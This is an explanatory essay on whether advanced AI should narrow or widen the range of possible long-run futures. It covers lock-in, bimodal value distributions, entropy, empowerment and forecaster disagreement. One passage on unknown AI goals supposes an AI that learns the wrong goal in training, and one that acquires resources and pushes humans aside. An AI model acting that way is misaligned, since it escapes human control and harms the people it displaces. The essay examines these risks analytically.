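# Should we narrow or widen the range of possible futures as advanced AI arrives?

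## What does it mean to narrow or widen the distribution of possible futures?

The distribution of possible futures is the set of probabilities that a well-informed observer would now give to the different ways the long-run future could go. Philosophers and AI strategists disagree about what people should do to that distribution as AI systems become more capable. Some want to narrow it, so that fewer outcomes, or at least fewer terrible ones, have a serious chance of happening. Others want to widen it, or to stop it from shrinking, so that later and better-informed people still have something to decide. Part of the disagreement is about what "narrow" and "wide" mean, which is less clear than it seems.

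Advanced AI has no agreed definition. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last for months. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) uses a somewhat more demanding definition, an AI system that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Either definition will do for most arguments about the long run. The transition is the period, perhaps years or decades long, in which such systems arrive and economies, armies and governments reorganise around them. Nobody knows how it will go. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sets out five scenarios. According to *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the study, they range from a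 new AI winter (a long slump in progress) to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions and plausibly trillions of years. A few decades could then matter for millions of years, because a great deal would depend on which goals those institutions adopt early on. The paper also considers three other possibilities for the very long run: humanity will almost certainly die out, evolution or moral reflection will push intelligent life towards the same end whatever anyone does now, or the choices of intelligent beings will stay unpredictable forever. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that such lasting institutions are feasible, and mostly leave open how likely they are.

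An obvious objection is that nothing in human history has stayed fixed for that long. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill answers with the analogy of a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. The analogy shows that past turbulence doesn't rule out a settled future, but it gives no reason to think that history is settling now. An argument for that has to rest on the mechanisms that could make the future settle. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) takes up a different worry, that effects on the far future may be nearly impossible to predict. Both could be right, since the long run might depend on this century even if nobody alive can tell which way a given act pushes it.

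### Options, probabilities and ignorance

"Spread" can mean the range of futures that some actor or civilisation could choose to bring about (the option set), the probability distribution over how good the future will be, or a forecaster's ignorance about the future. Any of these can change without the others changing.

Without a standard, the probabilities are only somebody's guess. Finnveden and his co-authors imagine an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, and who still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a similar standard called macrotheoretical chance. For example, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even", his claim was about politics and could be true even if the underlying physics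 were deterministic. But Greaves notes that psychology, social science and chemistry all describe the world at a higher level than microphysics, and it isn't clear which of them should set the chances. She leans towards using the probabilities that a given body of evidence supports. What matters for the debate about narrowing is that the observer knows much more than today's forecasters but still doesn't know how everything ends.

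Two of Greaves's imaginary cases help distinguish the readings. In *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. The best futures are still possible, but nearly all the probability has moved to bad ones. The second case is a slight variation in which the regime already rules and secretly acquires the technology that makes it so durable. Overthrowing the regime is still possible, and the public's forecasts stay the same because the public doesn't know about the technology, so only an informed observer's probabilities change.

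In *Secret lock-in*, a dictatorship is already permanent, but only its inner circle knows. When the public finds out, people come to expect one of a few grim futures. The discovery doesn't change what anyone can do, or what an informed observer expected all along. Greaves's sense is that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and the discovery is only evidence of it. So a sudden narrowing of everyone's forecasts may only reflect people learning about something that has already happened.

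The set of options can also change while the probabilities of different futures stay the same. The essay series *AI Prospects* describes AI-enabled developments that, in combination, could create options which might become real if people widely understood them. Suppose a civilisation gains an option it never uses. For example, its engineers learn how to send ships to other galaxies, but it has no wish to go and never will. If informed observers and ordinary forecasters had all expected both the invention and the lack of interest, the civilisation has gained an option without any change in the probabilities.

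This is why people can have many options even when the distribution of possible futures is narrow. MacAskill notes that people in power may be able to change their society but never do it. Finnveden and his co-authors define lock-in (roughly, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes keep a non-trivial probability) by what will predictably happen, partly because it is hard to say what options a being has if its makers designed it to dislike certain changes. A definition based on bare possibility would help even less, because it would never rule out any future. As Greaves observes, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity down to the last atom.

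### Narrow and better are different properties

Measuring the spread in how good the future could be requires numbers for goodness. MacAskill (2025) uses gambles to assign them in *Better Futures*, a series he wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse. One future is more than twice as good as a second if a 50–50 gamble between the first and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. If near-term extinction has a value of 0 and some very good future has a value of 100, a future worth 40 is as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of the very good future and a 60% chance of extinction.

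Suppose that there are several possible futures, and that future $i$ has probability $p_i$ and value $v_i$. Four quantities are useful.

- Expected value, or the mean, is the average of the values, each weighted by its probability: $E[V] = \sum_i p_i v_i$.
- Variance is the average squared distance from that mean: $\mathrm{Var}(V) = \sum_i p_i (v_i - E[V])^2$. It grows when values lie far apart.
- Entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. It is the average number of yes-or-no questions, asked as efficiently as possible, that it would take to find out which future happens. It takes no account of value.
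- Tail probability is the chance of ending at or below some threshold $t$, written $P(V \le t)$.

Here is a made-up case with four equally likely futures, worth 0, 40, 60 and 100, and some ways to change it. The threshold for a terrible outcome is 10.

| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Chance of 10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 40, 60, 100, equally likely | 50 | 1,300 | 2 | 25% |
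| The probability of 0 moves to 40 | 60 | 600 | 1.5 | 0% |
| 40 for certain | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 for certain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| The best future rises from 100 to 200 | 75 | 5,675 | 2 | 25% |
| The worst future falls from 0 to −100 | 25 | 5,675 | 2 | 25% |

Moving the probability of catastrophe to the future worth 40 makes the distribution both narrower and better. Guaranteeing 40 makes it narrower still and also removes the catastrophe, but it eliminates the two best futures, which lowers the mean below its original value. Variance and entropy are both zero whether the certain outcome is 40 or catastrophe, so neither measure distinguishes the two.

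Widening is just as ambiguous. Doubling the value of the best future raises the mean to 75, while lowering the worst one to −100 (a future worse than extinction, perhaps one full of suffering) reduces it to 25. The variance is 5,675 in both cases. Tail probability doesn't distinguish them either, because it measures how likely a terrible outcome is but not how bad it would be.

Entropy also depends on how finely one sorts the futures. If the future worth 60 is split into two equally likely versions that differ only in which language most people speak, entropy rises from 2 bits to 2.25 while the variance stays at 1,300. If instead only the futures worth 0 and 100 remain, at even odds, entropy falls from 2 bits to 1 and the variance nearly doubles, to 2,500. Someone who wants "a wide range of futures" should say whether that means many kinds of future or large differences in how good they are,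 because a policy can increase one and reduce the other.

A narrower distribution is therefore not the same as a better one. When values are defined by gambles, a sure 50 and a gamble with a mean of 50 are equally good by definition, so spread in value is neither good nor bad in itself. Anyone who disagrees has to reject one of the assumptions behind this definition, most likely independence, the assumption that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect leaves their order unchanged. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that a moral view could violate such assumptions without being obviously unreasonable. They also distinguish what to hope for from what to choose, since a gamble with the whole future may have the higher value and still be wrong to take on other people's behalf.

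### Two peaks or a smooth spread

The made-up case puts half of its probability in the middle of the scale, but many people who worry about AI think outcomes there are unlikely. The short essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value* describes a simplified story that it associates with the online forum LessWrong. In this story, someone builds an immensely powerful AI. If the builders have solved alignment (the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals they intend), the result is close to utopia, and if they haven't, everybody dies. The probability curve for this story has one peak near 0% of possible value and another near 100%.

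*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines this picture precisely and calls it Dichotomy. Nearly all the probability lies either near zero value or in a region of high value, and no available action can move an outcome outside these two clusters. The last condition is strong. If it holds, we can change only the share of probability in each cluster, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome looks natural to people who hold the picture.

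In the two-peaked picture, the same work on preventing catastrophe can narrow the distribution by an optimist's estimate and widen it by a pessimist's. With peaks at exactly 0 and 100 and a probability $p$ of the good one, the variance is $10{,}000 \times p(1-p)$. Raising $p$ from 50% to 90% reduces the variance from 2,500 to 900, but raising it from 10% to 50%, an equally large improvement, increases the variance from 900 to 2,500.

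Three arguments in *Beyond Existential Risk* could support Dichotomy, and its authors accept none of them:

1. Any civilisation that is good enough to achieve 1% of possible value might be drawn on towards 90%. But an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care.
2. Value might have a ceiling that most surviving civilisations would reach. The ceiling would have to be low enough for that and yet high enough that the world isn't near it already, and badness doesn't seem to have a matching floor, so the bad futures would still spread out.
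3. The best uses of resources might be more than a thousand times better than almost all other likely uses, so that everything short of the best rounds to nothing. On this the authors are agnostic.

Their better objection applies even if the best uses are that extreme. Different groups may divide up the resources of space, and if some use their share superbly while others waste it, the total value could land anywhere between the peaks. They add that someone who is unsure whether the distribution has two peaks should average over the possible shapes, and that this average will give some probability to outcomes between the peaks. But they concede that the two peaks can survive the averaging if the best futures are far better when Dichotomy is true than when it is false.

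*How binary is longterm value*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that distributions with the same average can have very different spreads. It plots future value as a fraction of the maximum in a family of curves that all have a mean of 0.5, ranging from nearly all-or-nothing, with peaks at both ends, to completely flat. On a scale of 0 to 100, the extreme cases have variances of 2,500 and about 833. One respondent defends the two-peaked shape by arguing that value spans so many orders of magnitude that most lesser futures are practically zero next to the best one, which might contain $10^{50}$ happy lives per century. Another replies that value could follow a lognormal curve, spread across all those orders of magnitude without a second peak. That is correct, but nearly all of such a curve would sit close to zero when plotted as a fraction of the maximum, so it doesn't support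 a smooth spread across that range.

The shape of the distribution therefore depends partly on how we measure value, and no one has data to settle it. The essay against the two-peaked story relies instead on expectations that AI capability will build up gradually, that AI systems will be superhuman in only some fields, that many parties will compromise, and that trade with AIs will be fairly easy. It explicitly presents its curve as a rough personal sketch. MacAskill's rough numbers suggest another shape. He thinks that humanity has a more than 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that if it does, the expected value of the future is less than 10% of the best feasible value. That puts a peak at zero and leaves a great deal of probability well short of the top. The strict form of dichotomy requires so much that it is probably false, but a distribution with two peaks and substantial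 probability between them remains quite believable.

### Predicting a narrower future and wanting one

In his essay on path-dependence, MacAskill personally estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than the risk of extinction or of AI taking over. This forecast doesn't imply that the future will get better, or that anyone should try to reduce the variance.

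The made-up case shows what such a forecast amounts to. Suppose that this century settles only one thing, whether the world is heading for one of the futures worth 0 and 60 or one of those worth 40 and 100, with even odds throughout. Afterwards the mean is either 30 or 70, and in both cases the remaining variance is 900. It was 1,300, so it has fallen by nearly a third. Nobody has improved anything, since the average of 30 and 70 is still 50. In general, if $C$ stands for how the century turns out,

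$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = E[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid C)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[V \mid C]).$$

The left side is today's variance. The first term on the right is the variance we should expect to remain afterwards, which can never be larger than today's. An observer with consistent probabilities should therefore expect the variance to fall or stay the same as events unfold. Forecasting a fall of a third means claiming that this century will settle a third of the current uncertainty about the future's value. Particular events can still increase the variance. For example, if the century leaves only the futures worth 0 and 100, the variance rises to 2,500.

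Narrowing, as an aim, means acting now to concentrate probability on fewer kinds of future, or on a smaller range of value, so that less depends on luck and on decisions nobody has yet made. Widening means acting now so that many kinds of future keep a real probability and later people, or other beings, settle more of the matter themselves. Each aim needs a further claim to justify it. The case for narrowing assumes that the remaining futures are good, or at least that the lost ones were mostly bad. The case for widening assumes that those who choose later will choose well enough to justify the wait. Option value, the extra worth of leaving choices open while there is more to learn, is relevant to this second assumption.

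A person can want to narrow some parts of the distribution and widen others. MacAskill predicts narrowing, and in *Better Futures* he proposes some measures to keep options open and others to steer the trajectory. He hopes for a condition he calls viatopia, which probably combines a very low risk of existential catastrophe with many possible futures still open. The two aims conflict when measures that would remove the worst futures would also remove good ones that later people might have chosen.

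## Does more capability bring more options and less certainty?

There is good support for the claim that advanced AI will give people many more options, but it doesn't follow that the future will be less predictable. Someone who can do more can also get what they want more reliably, so an observer who knows what they want may find them easier to predict. To conclude that more capability brings less certainty, we also need premises about who is choosing and what they want.

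Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. AI makes people, or AI systems themselves, more capable, and this enlarges the option set (the futures they could choose).
2. New capabilities combine with each other and with old ones, so options grow faster than the number of capabilities.
3. Physical and practical limits then settle less of what happens, and choices settle more.
4. The choosers are numerous and hard to predict.
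5. So a well-informed observer should be less certain about the future than before.

Writers on AI mostly defend parts of the claim that more capability brings more options and less certainty. Eric Drexler, the engineer behind the *AI Prospects* series, argues that options will grow. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of the series, he defines implementation capacity as the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. He expects AI to speed up each of these stages, including the development of AI, and calls the resulting range of options unprecedented. But he doesn't conclude that the future is unpredictable, and in *AI Prospects* he argues that competition limits what anyone can do in the near term, so our options are also narrower than they seem.

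The physicist Michael Nielsen is more worried about what the new options will be. His *Which Future?* (2026) argues that a deep enough understanding of nature always gives power for both good and ill. Gene therapy, for example, needs viruses that can enter human cells and evade the immune system, and whoever learns to control those properties can also use them to make a virus more dangerous. Quantum mechanics contributed to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. If he is right, more capability adds both very good and very bad options.

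Technology limits which decisions people can make but doesn't force any particular one. Around 500 BCE, broadly similar technology supported both Athenian democracy and the Persian Empire, a monarchy with many millions of subjects. This makes it plausible that people's choices determine more of what happens as technology limits them less, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone could have predicted those choices.

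### How quickly options multiply

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. Each successful combination can then be combined with other ideas. Edison, for example, planned electric lighting for homes by combining his light bulb with the idea of a distribution network, which he took from the gas industry.

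*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives a simple example. A hundred ideas make 4,950 different pairs. Most pairs are useless, such as chicken ice cream, but if 1% are viable, testing all of them yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 4,950 have already been tested. If we continue by the same rule, testing each pair once and rounding down, the number of ideas grows slowly for several rounds and then much faster, to 209, 316, 596, 1,871 and then 17,591.

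The number of combinations grows even faster if they can be any size. With $N$ ingredients, each either in or out of a recipe, there are $2^N - 1$ possible recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,023 recipes, and twenty make more than a million.

But the example assumes that somebody tests every pair. If people can test only 1,000 pairs per round, they gain ten ideas each time and have 160 after the same six rounds, instead of 17,591. Weitzman's main conclusion was that our ability to process potential new ideas into usable form ultimately limits growth, since there are always plenty of potential ideas. The economist Charles Jones likewise treats the number of possible recipes as practically infinite and the ability to evaluate them as the constraint. An untested recipe is a possibility in nature, but a civilisation can't yet choose to use it. So the explosive version of the argument holds only if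 AI relieves this limit on evaluating and developing ideas, rather than just generating more of them.

It also matters whether the new combinations are very different from what came before. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but pay more when they succeed. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps a firm's rivals, who displace its inventions sooner and so reduce the reward for a risky project. The model represents the power of AI in research as

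$$\lambda = m^{\phi}\,\alpha^{\kappa}\,(1-\alpha)^{1-\kappa},$$

where $m$ is how productive the AI is, $\alpha$ is the share of research tasks that it performs, and $\phi$ and $\kappa$ are constants between 0 and 1. For a given $m$, this power is greatest when $\alpha = \kappa$, and it drops to zero when AI does everything. Firms in the model therefore attempt more distant combinations as automation begins and less distant ones once it goes past a threshold. At full automation the best distance is zero.

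That last result depends heavily on the formula's assumption that research without humans has no power. Bazzichi and his co-authors justify it on the grounds that AI tends to work best in fields that already have plenty of data, and that researchers who use similar systems may end up pursuing the same ideas. Both are reasonable worries about present systems, but they would apply less to an AI that could supply whatever human researchers now contribute. Still, the model shows how AI could produce many new options that are mostly small variations on old ones. That would raise the entropy of the distribution of possible futures but barely change the variance in value.

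Nielsen draws a different lesson from the rapid growth in possible combinations. He thinks that almost all possible technologies will never be invented. The simplest inventions may have been inevitable, but later ones have too many possible paths for that, so people's ideas and institutions strongly influence which technologies exist. This is the best support for the claim that choices increasingly determine what happens. It also means that anyone who can influence those institutions can influence which futures remain likely.

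### Measuring options in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a formal measure of options in 2005 and called it empowerment. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces it with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open and no plan to buy one. They value being prepared, and empowerment is an attempt to quantify this.

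Let $A$ be what an actor does and $S$ the later state of the world, as far as the actor can perceive it. Empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S), \qquad I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

Here $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the later state before one learns what the actor did, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty after. The difference is how much information the action carries into the later state. The maximum is over all the ways the actor might choose, so empowerment is the most information its choices could carry. Empowerment is zero if nothing the actor does makes a perceptible difference. If every action has one definite result and the actor can reach $n$ distinguishable outcomes, empowerment is $\log_2 n$ bits, so each doubling of the reachable outcomes adds one bit.

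Empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can reach, not how many ways it can reach them. Suppose an agent on a large grid can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. In one step it can reach five squares, so its empowerment is about 2.3 bits. In two steps it has 25 possible sequences of moves, but many end on the same square, so it can reach only 13 squares, or about 3.7 bits. In a dead end with walls on three sides, it can reach only two squares in one step, or 1 bit.

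Salge and his co-authors stress that this measures an agent's *potential* influence. The pattern of choices that reaches the maximum may not resemble what the agent would actually do. In the open-grid example, the agent would have to be equally likely to end on each square, but most agents are trying to get somewhere in particular.

### Why more options can mean less uncertainty

Rearranging the definition shows where the argument goes wrong. If $A$ now follows the actor's real behaviour, the observer's uncertainty is

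$$H(S) = I(A;S) + H(S \mid A).$$

The first term on the right is how much the actor's choices actually influence the outcome. The second is how much still depends on luck after the actor has chosen. Empowerment is an upper limit on the first term. More capability raises this limit, but the first term can stay the same, and better control usually reduces the second.

For example, suppose a village's harvest can turn out in four equally likely ways, depending on the rain. The villagers can't influence which one occurs, so their empowerment is zero and an observer's uncertainty is 2 bits. Then they build an irrigation system that lets them pick any of the four harvests, which raises their empowerment to 2 bits. They pick the largest harvest every year, so the observer's uncertainty falls to zero. The harvest now depends entirely on choice rather than physical limits, as the argument predicts,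 but it has become easier to forecast.

The same thing can happen when the number of options grows. An actor who picks at random from four options leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. Now give the actor 64 options and an aim that the observer knows. It picks the option that best serves this aim 99% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other 63 at random. The uncertainty is

$$-0.99\log_2 0.99 \;-\; 0.01\log_2\frac{0.01}{63} \approx 0.14 \text{ bits}.$$

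The actor has sixteen times as many options, and the observer has about a fourteenth of the uncertainty. If the observer doesn't know the aim, but thinks it is equally likely to be any of several aims that favour different options, much of the uncertainty comes back. These figures are all illustrative:

| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Observer's uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Four outcomes, luck decides | 0 | 2 |
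| Four options, random choice | 2 | 2 |
| 64 options, known aim | 6 | 0.14 |
| 64 options, four equally likely aims | 6 | 2.1 |
| 64 options, eight equally likely aims | 6 | 3.1 |
| 64 options, random choice | 6 | 6 |

Even with 64 options, there must be about four equally likely aims before the observer is as uncertain as they would be about a random choice from four options.

An account of optimisation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, explains why. He defines optimising as hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. To measure it, he ranks the possible outcomes by how much the actor prefers them and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that happened. The amount of optimisation, in bits, is the number of times the whole space must be halved to get down to that fraction. Getting the best of 64 outcomes takes 6 bits, and getting the best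 of a million takes about 20.

Skill at achieving a goal makes the outcome predictable in the ways that matter to whoever is pursuing it, but can leave everything else open. Nearly all the ways of arranging a few thousand tonnes of steel would fail to carry traffic across a river. But if a competent firm has a contract to build a bridge, we can be fairly sure that traffic will cross, even if we have no idea what the bridge will look like.

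More generally, suppose that the actor has $n$ options and the observer knows that it will choose one of the best $k$. The observer's uncertainty is then at most

$$\log_2 k = \log_2 n - \log_2 \frac{n}{k}.$$

New options increase the first term on the right, and skill at choosing among them increases the second. If AI increases both terms at the same rate, this limit on the uncertainty doesn't change.

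In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that someone who pursues one of $N$ possible goals needs at most $\log_2 N$ bits of influence, however much the environment offers. In one of their examples, a person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. One robot assistant lets her flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each step, but blocks her from reaching her goal. She has $8^3 = 512$ possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets her reach any of the four goals, but this gives her only about 3.7 bits.

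The example is meant as a warning against building AI assistants to maximise their users' empowerment, but it also bears on forecasting. In the case with 9 bits, an observer who cares only about which goal the person reaches has no uncertainty, because she never reaches any. In the other case she has far fewer options but is harder for that observer to predict, because she is equally likely to reach any of four goals, which is 2 bits of uncertainty.

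### Unknown aims and unintended results

One possible defense of the argument is that nobody will know what goals advanced AI systems have. In an essay on what they call the prediction problem, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A spectator can't predict its next move but can predict that the move will bring it closer to winning. They accept that safety doesn't require predicting every move, but they object that we know AlphaGo's goal and would not know the goal of a much more general system.

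A system's goal might mean one of three things. If the goal is just a summary of how the system tends to behave, we have to predict its behaviour before we can know the goal. If the system learns its goal in training, it may learn the wrong one. A robot trained to find the red square in a maze may have learned to seek red ground instead, and start painting the floor red once it has paint. Writing the goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but engineers don't know how to do that for the kinds of system that look most promising.

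Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also make a more ambitious argument that prediction may be impossible. They claim that no intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates. They conclude that no fairly simple procedure can predict whether a system's behaviour would be safe, because a sufficiently intelligent system could run that procedure on itself and skip the deliberation.

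Even if this argument works, it doesn't show that the future is open. The premise is about certainty, and an observer who is 99% confident isn't certain but has very little uncertainty left. They also grant that an outside observer who knew enough about someone's brain could in principle predict that person's decisions. Their point about goals is more useful here, because not knowing the goals can restore several bits of uncertainty at once.

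How much uncertainty an actor's unknown goals add depends on whether different goals lead to different outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that if a hundred goals produce only two kinds of observable behaviour, watching the behaviour can reveal at most one bit of information about the goal. By the same reasoning, not knowing which of the hundred goals an actor has can add at most one bit of uncertainty about its behaviour. Power is useful for a wide range of goals, so an observer who has no idea of an AI system's ultimate goal might still be fairly confident that it would try to acquire resources. If most of its possible goals would lead it to push humans aside, not knowing which one it has would leave little uncertainty about what happens to humans.

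The other way to rescue the argument is to say that actors won't get the results they intend. Nielsen's example is Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly believed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would be inert. Fallout killed people, though the number is disputed. Even when people's aim is clear, as it was here, a new capability can increase $H(S \mid A)$ if they start using it before they understand it.

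This seems to me the most direct route from capability to uncertainty.

More capability brings more options and less certainty even with a single actor whose aim everybody knows. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that nobody could predict the transformations technology would bring, and that most first guesses about them were wrong.

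Some limits on prediction also remain even with better understanding. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, give the example of weather forecasts, which after about ten days do worse than a guess from historical averages. If errors double every day, making the first measurement a thousand times more precise adds only about ten days of useful forecasts. No amount of intelligence can remove this limit, because no measurement is perfectly precise.

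But an actor doesn't always have to predict a system to control the outcome. One commenter on the essay replies that intelligence is about acting to "funnel the probability mass of the universe in intended directions". People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, but they build houses that stay dry in any weather. A good pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its path is hardest to predict. Another commenter adds that this kind of control needs constant correction, and that anyone who loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses control of it. Chaos therefore keeps the future open mainly in matters that people can't or don't keep correcting.

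### Many choosers, and choosers in conflict

The argument also assumes that there are many choosers, but if the long run depends on totals and averages, a larger number of independent choosers makes it more predictable. Suppose that a hundred people each choose between two options by tossing a coin. It takes 100 bits to describe exactly who chose what, but the number of people who choose the first option will be between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. With a million people, the share choosing the first option would almost certainly be within a fraction of a percentage point of one half.

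If the outcome depends on the most reckless actor, adding actors has a different effect. Nielsen worries that science will eventually find "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods by which an ordinary person or a small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Suppose each actor with such a recipe independently has a 1% chance of using it. With one actor, catastrophe is unlikely and the uncertainty is about 0.08 bits. With 70 actors, the chance that at least one uses it is about 50%, and the uncertainty reaches its maximum of 1 bit. With 1,000 actors, catastrophe is almost certain, and the uncertainty is close to zero again. So as the capability spreads, the future becomes less certain and then more certain.

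Conflict supports the argument better, because it can give actors a reason to be unpredictable. Suppose a fugitive can hide in any of several places and a searcher has time to check only one. Everyone knows what both of them want, but the fugitive still does best by choosing at random, because the searcher could exploit any pattern. More options therefore bring more uncertainty about where the fugitive is, from 1 bit with two hiding places to 6 bits with 64.

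But the extra hiding places add uncertainty only about where the fugitive hides. With two places, the fugitive escapes half the time, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about who wins. With 64 places, the fugitive escapes about 98% of the time, and that uncertainty falls to about 0.12 bits. Conflict therefore keeps the long-run outcome uncertain only if the new options leave the two sides fairly evenly matched.

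Conflict also complicates the claim that more capability brings more options. As *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes, the definition of empowerment for one agent doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents. What one actor can achieve depends on what the others do. Each of two armies may be able to take a hill if the other stays at home, but they can't both hold it, so adding up what each actor could do alone overstates what they can do together. If both armies become stronger, each may gain weapons and plans without being able to bring about any future it couldn't before.

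Drexler argues that no actor can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve, what rivals have developed or acquired in secret, how reliable intelligence reports are, or how a conflict between AI systems would turn out. He expects these unknowns to last until it is too late for the racers to change course. They are a good reason not to give any single competitor a high chance of winning. But this argument depends on ignorance about the competitors' relative strength, and would hold even if each of them had only a few options.

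This uncertainty is also about who will win, which may have little effect on what the world is like afterwards. If two competitors would do much the same thing after winning, the range of long-run futures is almost as narrow in a close race as it would be if the winner were known in advance. The race matters a great deal if they would build very different societies, but the uncertainty may last only until one of them wins. Drexler thinks the uncertainty gives rivals a reason to cooperate. If they did, there would be less conflict and one less reason for the future to be unpredictable.

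### What disagreement among forecasters shows

People who think about advanced AI disagree about where it is heading. Nielsen reports that well-informed people disagree intensely about whether artificial superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks) could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe. He also found biology experts sharply divided over whether AI models will be able to design viruses nearly from scratch. In 2024 he guessed, without much confidence, that superintelligence was most likely one to three decades away, with a considerable chance that it would come sooner or later than that.

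A group of forecasters can be divided even if none of them thinks the future is wide open, so all this doesn't necessarily show that it is. Suppose half of them give a good long-run outcome a 95% chance and the other half give it 5%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. Yet each forecaster has only about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The remaining 0.71 bits come from the disagreement between the two camps. An observer who knew which camp had the better arguments might be almost as confident as its members.

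Nielsen thinks people's views on catastrophic risk depend heavily on their training. Physicists and chemists have spent years learning how much potential lies hidden in matter, and tend to find it plausible that someone will discover a recipe for ruin. He suspects that economists have a weaker sense of this potential but a better understanding of scarcity and how economies work. This is his impression, and he cites no survey to support it. If he is right, much of the disagreement comes from forecasters' education and would exist even if the future were already settled.

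He also gives reasons why the two camps may not come to agree. If someone can describe a detailed path to extinction, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence, so the example doesn't show what superintelligence would add. People who do find such a path have good reason not to publish it. And a very convincing argument that disaster was coming would probably lead people to prevent it. Forecasters can therefore keep disagreeing for a long time, whatever the true chances of disaster are, because the decisive evidence is dangerous or impossible to produce.

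Differing forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are even weaker evidence that the future is open, because people can disagree by decades about the date and still expect the same outcome, or agree on the date and expect opposite outcomes. Agreement doesn't show that the future is closed either, since every forecaster may have overlooked the same thing, as the designers of Castle Bravo did. Better evidence of an open future would be forecasters who had the same information and had heard each other's arguments, but each still gave substantial probability to several very different outcomes. Even then, they might be missing a fact that would show which outcome to expect.

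## Could advanced AI narrow the future without anyone aiming at it?

Advanced AI could narrow the range of possible futures without anyone intending it, even as it gives people many more options. People who only want to stay in office, stay alive or keep up with a rival might together eliminate most of the long-run outcomes that now have a real chance. Some group might become able to keep its values or its power indefinitely, or competition might determine what survives and leave nobody able to choose anything else.

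### What lock-in means

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a drop in a well-informed observer's uncertainty about the long-run future. A feature of that future locks in at a given time if the observer is notably uncertain beforehand about how it will turn out, but afterwards gives a non-trivial probability to only a much smaller set of possibilities.

The definition of lock-in covers more than frozen societies. It also includes human extinction, and the moment when many independent groups of colonists have left in different directions and can never coordinate again, even if each group keeps changing. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill gives the example of a contest that makes either the United States or China the world's dominant power. The winner's government might change dramatically afterwards, but its victory could still make some long-run outcomes much more likely than others.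 He therefore treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence (where later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise), with no sharp line between the two.

Finnveden and his co-authors worry most about global value lock-in, in which every powerful actor ends up with values from a small part of the original range and is very unlikely to adopt any others. They count it as lock-in even if it eventually ends, as long as it lasts millions of years. They admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's idea of a good society from the settled views of a society that has reflected for a long time and would still change its mind for a good reason. Both narrow the range of possible futures, but only the rash decision gives up the chance to correct a mistake.

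### How an institution could last for millions of years

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that such institutions are feasible because AGI would make it possible to store values exactly, carry them out faithfully and prevent anyone or anything from destroying the institution.

The Bible preserves some of what its writers thought, but nobody can ask them about a dilemma that a new technology creates. An institution with AGI could store whole minds and consult them about new cases. These minds could be emulations of human brains or AI systems that had studied the institution's purpose in detail.

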